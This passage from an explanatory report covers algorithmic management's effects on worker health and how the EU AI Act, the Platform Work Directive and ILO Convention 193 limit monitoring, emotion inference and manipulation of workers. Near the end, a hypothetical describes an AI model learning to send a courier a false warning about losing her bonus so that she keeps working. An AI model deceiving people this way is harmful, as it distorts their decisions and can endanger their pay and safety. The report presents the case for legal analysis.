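Despite these weaknesses, some patterns appear across countries and kinds of work. The most consistent is that monitoring and restriction are associated with worse outcomes than guidance. Of the three functions Müller and colleagues examined, only monitoring was reliably linked to all five health problems. The Chinese riders wanted to leave when the software tracked them, but not when it guided them. An American survey by the Washington Center for Equitable Growth (2024) linked poorer health to monitoring that employers use to discipline or punish workers.

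The purpose of monitoring may therefore matter more than the monitoring itself. Deng, Lu and colleagues found in *The power of precision* that, in ordinary employment, algorithmic monitoring and performance management could improve employees' wellbeing by making them see their organization as fairer. An employee whose manager has favourites may be glad of an accurate record of her work, but she would probably be less glad if it also counted her toilet breaks.

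A second pattern is that software increases both the demands on workers and the resources they have to meet them. *Algorithmic management and psychosocial risks at work* (Bowdler, Lahti and colleagues, 2026) reviews 39 studies from 2022 to 2024 and finds more evidence of harm than of benefits, for which the evidence is limited and mostly theoretical. Demands usually rise, while autonomy and contact with colleagues shrink. The two Chinese studies of drivers published since then are more encouraging about competence, feedback and clear expectations. None of the surveys offers much evidence that software makes people feel closer to one another.

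Workers also seem to fare better when they understand the system and have some say over it. Bowdler and colleagues conclude that involving workers in decisions about the software helps more than transparency alone. *Algorithmic management and gig worker well-being* (2026) found a weaker link between algorithmic management and poor wellbeing among gig workers who thought unions were effective. This evidence is less reliable than the evidence on monitoring, because workers who like their platform may also be more likely to call it transparent.

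General stress-prevention programmes are unlikely to protect staff from the effects of management technology. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (2021) studied this using a 2019 survey of workplaces. Workplaces with an action plan against stress had fewer psychosocial risks overall, but the link between the technology and those risks was just as strong as in workplaces without one. If an employer's software sets impossible deadlines, changing the deadlines would probably help more than a stress programme.

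## Legal limits on manipulating and monitoring workers

In the European Union, two recent laws limit an employer's freedom to leave impossible deadlines in place once it learns that its software is setting them. The AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risks, and the Platform Work Directive covers people who get work through apps such as Uber. The International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency that sets labour standards, has also adopted a treaty on platform work, but many of the protections in these laws and the treaty are not yet in effect.

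| Law | Whom it protects | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act: ban on harmful manipulation | Everyone | Applies since 2 February 2025 |
| AI Act: ban on inferring emotions | Workers, job applicants and students | Applies since 2 February 2025 |
| AI Act: duties for high-risk employment systems | Workers and job applicants | Apply from 2 December 2027 |
| Platform Work Directive | People who work through platforms | Four of 27 countries met the deadline of 2 December 2026 |
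| ILO Convention No. 193 | Platform workers in countries that ratify it | Adopted in June 2026 |

### The ban on harmful manipulation

The AI Act bans an AI system for manipulation only if it meets every part of a demanding test:

- **Technique:** the system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- **Distorted decision:** these appreciably impair someone's ability to make an informed decision, or aim to, and so lead to a decision the person would not otherwise have made.
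- **Significant harm:** the decision causes significant harm to that person or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) give the fullest explanation of the practices banned by the EU AI Act. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

The ban also covers influence that people notice but cannot resist, so an open guilt trip could qualify, although some philosophers would not call it manipulation. A system can break the law even if nobody intended it to manipulate people, for example when it learns to do so because its training rewards the results. The ban does not apply if the manipulation is merely incidental and the provider took suitable precautions.

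Authorities normally judge whether a technique distorts decisions by its effect on an average member of the targeted group. That test alone would miss an AI manager that sends guilt messages only to the five employees in a hundred who can't refuse. The European Commission therefore accepts that authorities may consider the effect on particular individuals when the manipulation is personalized.

Significant harm is the hardest part to prove against retention software. The harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and authorities should consider how severe and lasting it is, how it accumulates, and how many people it affects. But the effect on each individual must also be significant. Suppose a false message keeps 10,000 couriers on the road for ten more minutes. They work nearly 1,700 extra hours in total, but each loses only ten minutes and earns something in that time, so the ban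 probably doesn't apply. If the app does this to the same courier on 250 nights a year, she loses about 42 hours, which makes a stronger case, though nobody can yet say whether it is strong enough.

EU consumer law has no minimum threshold of harm, so a fake countdown that hurries a customer into ordering dinner can be illegal even if it does little damage. Couriers have weaker protection against fake countdowns on their bonuses.

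A related ban covers systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. It does not require proof that the system impaired an informed decision, but it still requires significant harm. Debt, temporary unemployment and migration status may count as such situations, but loneliness does not. An AI manager that exploits an employee's loneliness would therefore have to meet the conditions of the general ban to be prohibited.

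Companies that break these bans risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. National authorities enforce the bans, and anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes this supervision as highly fragmented. Workers will also struggle to support a complaint, because each sees only her own messages, and the company holds the data that could show whether the messages changed anyone's decisions.

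### The ban on inferring emotions at work

The Act separately bans AI systems that infer workers' emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as their faces, voices, posture or way of typing. The ban covers contractors and volunteers as well as employees, and it applies without proof of harm. The European Commission gives examples of both banned and permitted systems.

| Use | Banned? |
|---|---|
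| Tracking call-centre agents' anger from their voices | Yes |
| Tracking customers' anger to help agents cope | No |
| Using emotion recognition to assess employees' motivation or job satisfaction | Yes |
| Using it to detect burnout or depression at work | Yes |
| Detecting a driver's fatigue to prevent accidents | No, because fatigue is a physical state |
| Inferring emotions from written text | No, because text is not biometric data |

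The Act makes exceptions for medical and safety reasons, but the Commission reads these exceptions narrowly. For example, an employer may use emotion recognition to assist an employee with autism. It may also measure stress in jobs where a lapse would be dangerous, such as those involving hazardous chemicals, but may not use the results to judge performance. Safety means protecting life and health, so preventing theft doesn't qualify.

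A coaching tool that tells call-centre agents they sound irritated is probably illegal in the EU. Genpact's chatbot, which calculates mood scores from employees' answers, would probably fall outside the ban if the answers are written. The ban depends on the kind of data a tool uses, which is a poor guide to how intrusive the tool is. Many people would rather have a camera detect their frown than have software search their emails for signs of unhappiness.

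The Commission would also allow emotion recognition for an employee's personal training if the results never reach human resources and do not affect the working relationship. The Act has no exception for training, so a court could disagree.

### High-risk duties, postponed to 2027

The Act permits many other systems for managing staff but classifies them as high-risk. McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* lists systems used to decide on terms of work, promotion or termination, to allocate tasks based on a person's behaviour or traits, and to monitor and evaluate performance. These systems will have to be accurate and allow human oversight, and their risks will have to be assessed and reduced. As passed in 2024, the Act also requires employers to tell workers before using such a system on them.

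These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, an amendment took effect that postponed them to 2 December 2027 for employment systems (European Parliament and Council, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026; Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*).

Employers won't be able to avoid the duties by having a manager approve whatever the software recommends. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), human involvement does not change a system's purpose and so does not remove its high-risk status. Systems for narrow or preparatory tasks are exempt unless they profile people, that is, use personal data to evaluate or predict something about them.

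A model that scores each employee's chance of resigning does that. If managers use the scores to decide on raises or promotions, as IBM's managers did, the model would almost certainly be high-risk. Mona, the AI agent that manages a café in Stockholm, probably would be too, since it decides on employees' leave.

Tools that help workers are harder to classify. Faegre Drinker's *Draft Commission Guidelines on High-Risk AI* reports that the high-risk category could include rating workers on deliveries per hour or on how often they decline tasks, but does not include monitoring that supports workers "rather than pushing for additional productivity". But the same tool can both support workers and increase their productivity. The call-centre assistant that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied raised output by helping agents solve problems.

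### What the Platform Work Directive adds

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, is more specific than the AI Act about management by software, and its limits on data are stricter. Platforms may not use automated systems to process any personal data about a worker's emotional or psychological state, whether from her voice, her messages or her taps on a screen. They also may not process her private conversations, collect data while she is off work, or predict whether she will exercise rights such as joining a union.

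A model that uses pauses and trip counts to predict when a courier will log off is probably still legal, but one that uses the same data to infer that she is discouraged is not. If the first model works mainly because it has learned to recognize discouragement, its legality is unclear.

Platforms must explain in plain language the main factors their software uses to make decisions, how much each one matters, and how a worker's behaviour affects the result. This includes decisions about the price of each job, so drivers on variable pay would learn more about why their earnings change, though not necessarily the exact formula.

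A human must make any decision to suspend or close an account. The platform must give written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect, and provide a contact person who can discuss it. If the worker asks for a review, the platform has two weeks to reply. If the decision violated the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, where that is impossible, compensate the worker. Some self-employed people count as business users under another EU law and do not get these rights to explanation and review.

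The rule most relevant to retention forbids platforms from using automated systems in a way that puts "undue pressure" on workers or otherwise endangers their safety or health. The Directive does not define undue pressure. The rule covers only people who have an employment relationship or whom the law treats as having one. A self-employed courier can seek its protection by claiming that the platform directs and controls her work. If the facts indicate that it does, the law presumes she is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise.

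The Directive also requires platforms to give workers a private way to contact one another. That could support relatedness, which the surveys suggest software rarely does.

All this depends on national laws, because a directive binds governments and a worker generally cannot enforce it directly against a private company. *Only four EU countries met the deadline* (Stawiska, 2026) reports that all but four countries missed the deadline of 2 December 2026. The day before, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) had counted three of the four, Italy, Slovakia and Estonia. *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (Haász, 2026) adds Lithuania. About half of the other countries were debating bills. Germany had not published a draft by late September, according to *Germany advances transposition of the EU Platform Work Directive* (Eurofound,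 2026). Countries that missed the deadline risk fines.

### The ILO's convention

The ILO adopted Convention No. 193 on 12 June 2026 by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions (Co-op News' *International Labour Conference adopts first convention on decent work*). It is the first global treaty to set binding standards for platform work, and it covers pay, safety, social security and algorithmic management (Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work*, 2026). It applies to self-employed workers as well as employees (Eurofound's *Adoption of ILO Convention No. 193*, 2026), so it covers more workers than the EU's rule on undue pressure.

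Only countries that ratify an ILO convention have to follow it, and conventions normally take effect a year after the second ratification, so this one is unlikely to help workers before mid-2027. It could matter most in countries that have no comparable law.

### A false warning and an honest coach

Suppose a delivery platform uses an AI model to choose messages that keep couriers working. It sends one courier the message "Log off now and you'll lose your €40 bonus," although she has already earned the bonus and cannot lose it.

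The message is deceptive under the AI Act, even if no engineer planned the lie and the model learned it from data on minutes worked. It probably also distorts her decision by misleading her about the main fact she needs. Platform records could be used to confirm this if couriers who got the message kept working much longer than a randomly chosen group who didn't.

Whether the ban applies depends on the likely harm. If the courier rides for another half hour at her usual pay, it probably doesn't apply. It probably does if the model sends the message mostly to couriers who have been riding for eleven hours, because a serious accident may then be reasonably likely. Most real cases would fall somewhere between these.

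The Directive might help her sooner, since a false threat to her pay looks like undue pressure. But pressure appears in the rule alongside risks to safety and health, so a court might ask for evidence of such a risk. She would also need to be an employee, or presumed to be one, in a country that has implemented the rule. Otherwise she may have to rely on ordinary contract or employment law.

The second hypothetical system is for call-centre agents. At the end of each day, it transcribes three of an agent's calls, marks her mistakes and suggests better wording. She knows that AI wrote the feedback, and nobody else sees it.

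This gives her accurate information that she can check and ignore, so it isn't manipulation. The ban on inferring emotions doesn't apply either, because the software analyzes only her words. If it also analyzed her voice and told her she had sounded impatient, the employer would have to rely on the Commission's doubtful exception for training.

Private feedback would probably avoid the high-risk duties too, because it supports her performance. If her manager starts using the number of mistakes to set her bonus, the tool becomes a system for evaluating workers. A tool that shows her manager only team averages is harder to classify, especially if the team has three people.

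### Objections from employers and platforms

Employers complain that they don't know what the rules will require. Parekh and Bell, in *EU Platform Work Directive*, emphasize the uncertainty about how each country will implement the Directive. A platform could face a different test of who counts as an employee in each of the 27 countries. This objection is fair for the rules on employment status but much weaker for the rules on software. Platforms already know, before any country implements the Directive, that a person must decide whether to close an account.

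Platforms can also argue that treating drivers as employees would threaten drivers' flexibility. Chen and colleagues' study of Uber drivers shows that drivers value this flexibility highly. The Directive doesn't require fixed shifts, but a platform that has to pay a minimum wage during quiet hours would have a reason to limit who can log in, which could leave some drivers worse off. However, most of the rules on data, information and human decisions also protect the self-employed, so governments can enforce those rules without making anyone an employee.

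People who understand a system may also exploit it, for instance by pretending that they are about to quit. The Directive reduces this risk, but does not eliminate it, by requiring platforms to disclose only the main factors and their relative importance. Disclosure is less risky for an employer that pays people fairly whether or not they threaten to leave.

The ban on inferring emotions may also block tools that would detect burnout early. That would be a loss if the tools worked well, but according to the Act's preamble, there are serious concerns about their scientific basis because people show emotions differently across cultures and situations. Workers who know that software monitors them for signs of burnout may also try harder to look cheerful. Employers can still ask workers how they are, give them breaks and reduce their workload.

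Employers had a reasonable case for more time to meet the high-risk duties, because the Commission published its draft guidelines only in May 2026, less than three months before the original deadline. The postponement gives companies 16 more months to prepare, but it also delays protections for workers. Until December 2027, an employer can use a model that predicts who will quit to help decide who gets a raise, without meeting any of the Act's high-risk duties.
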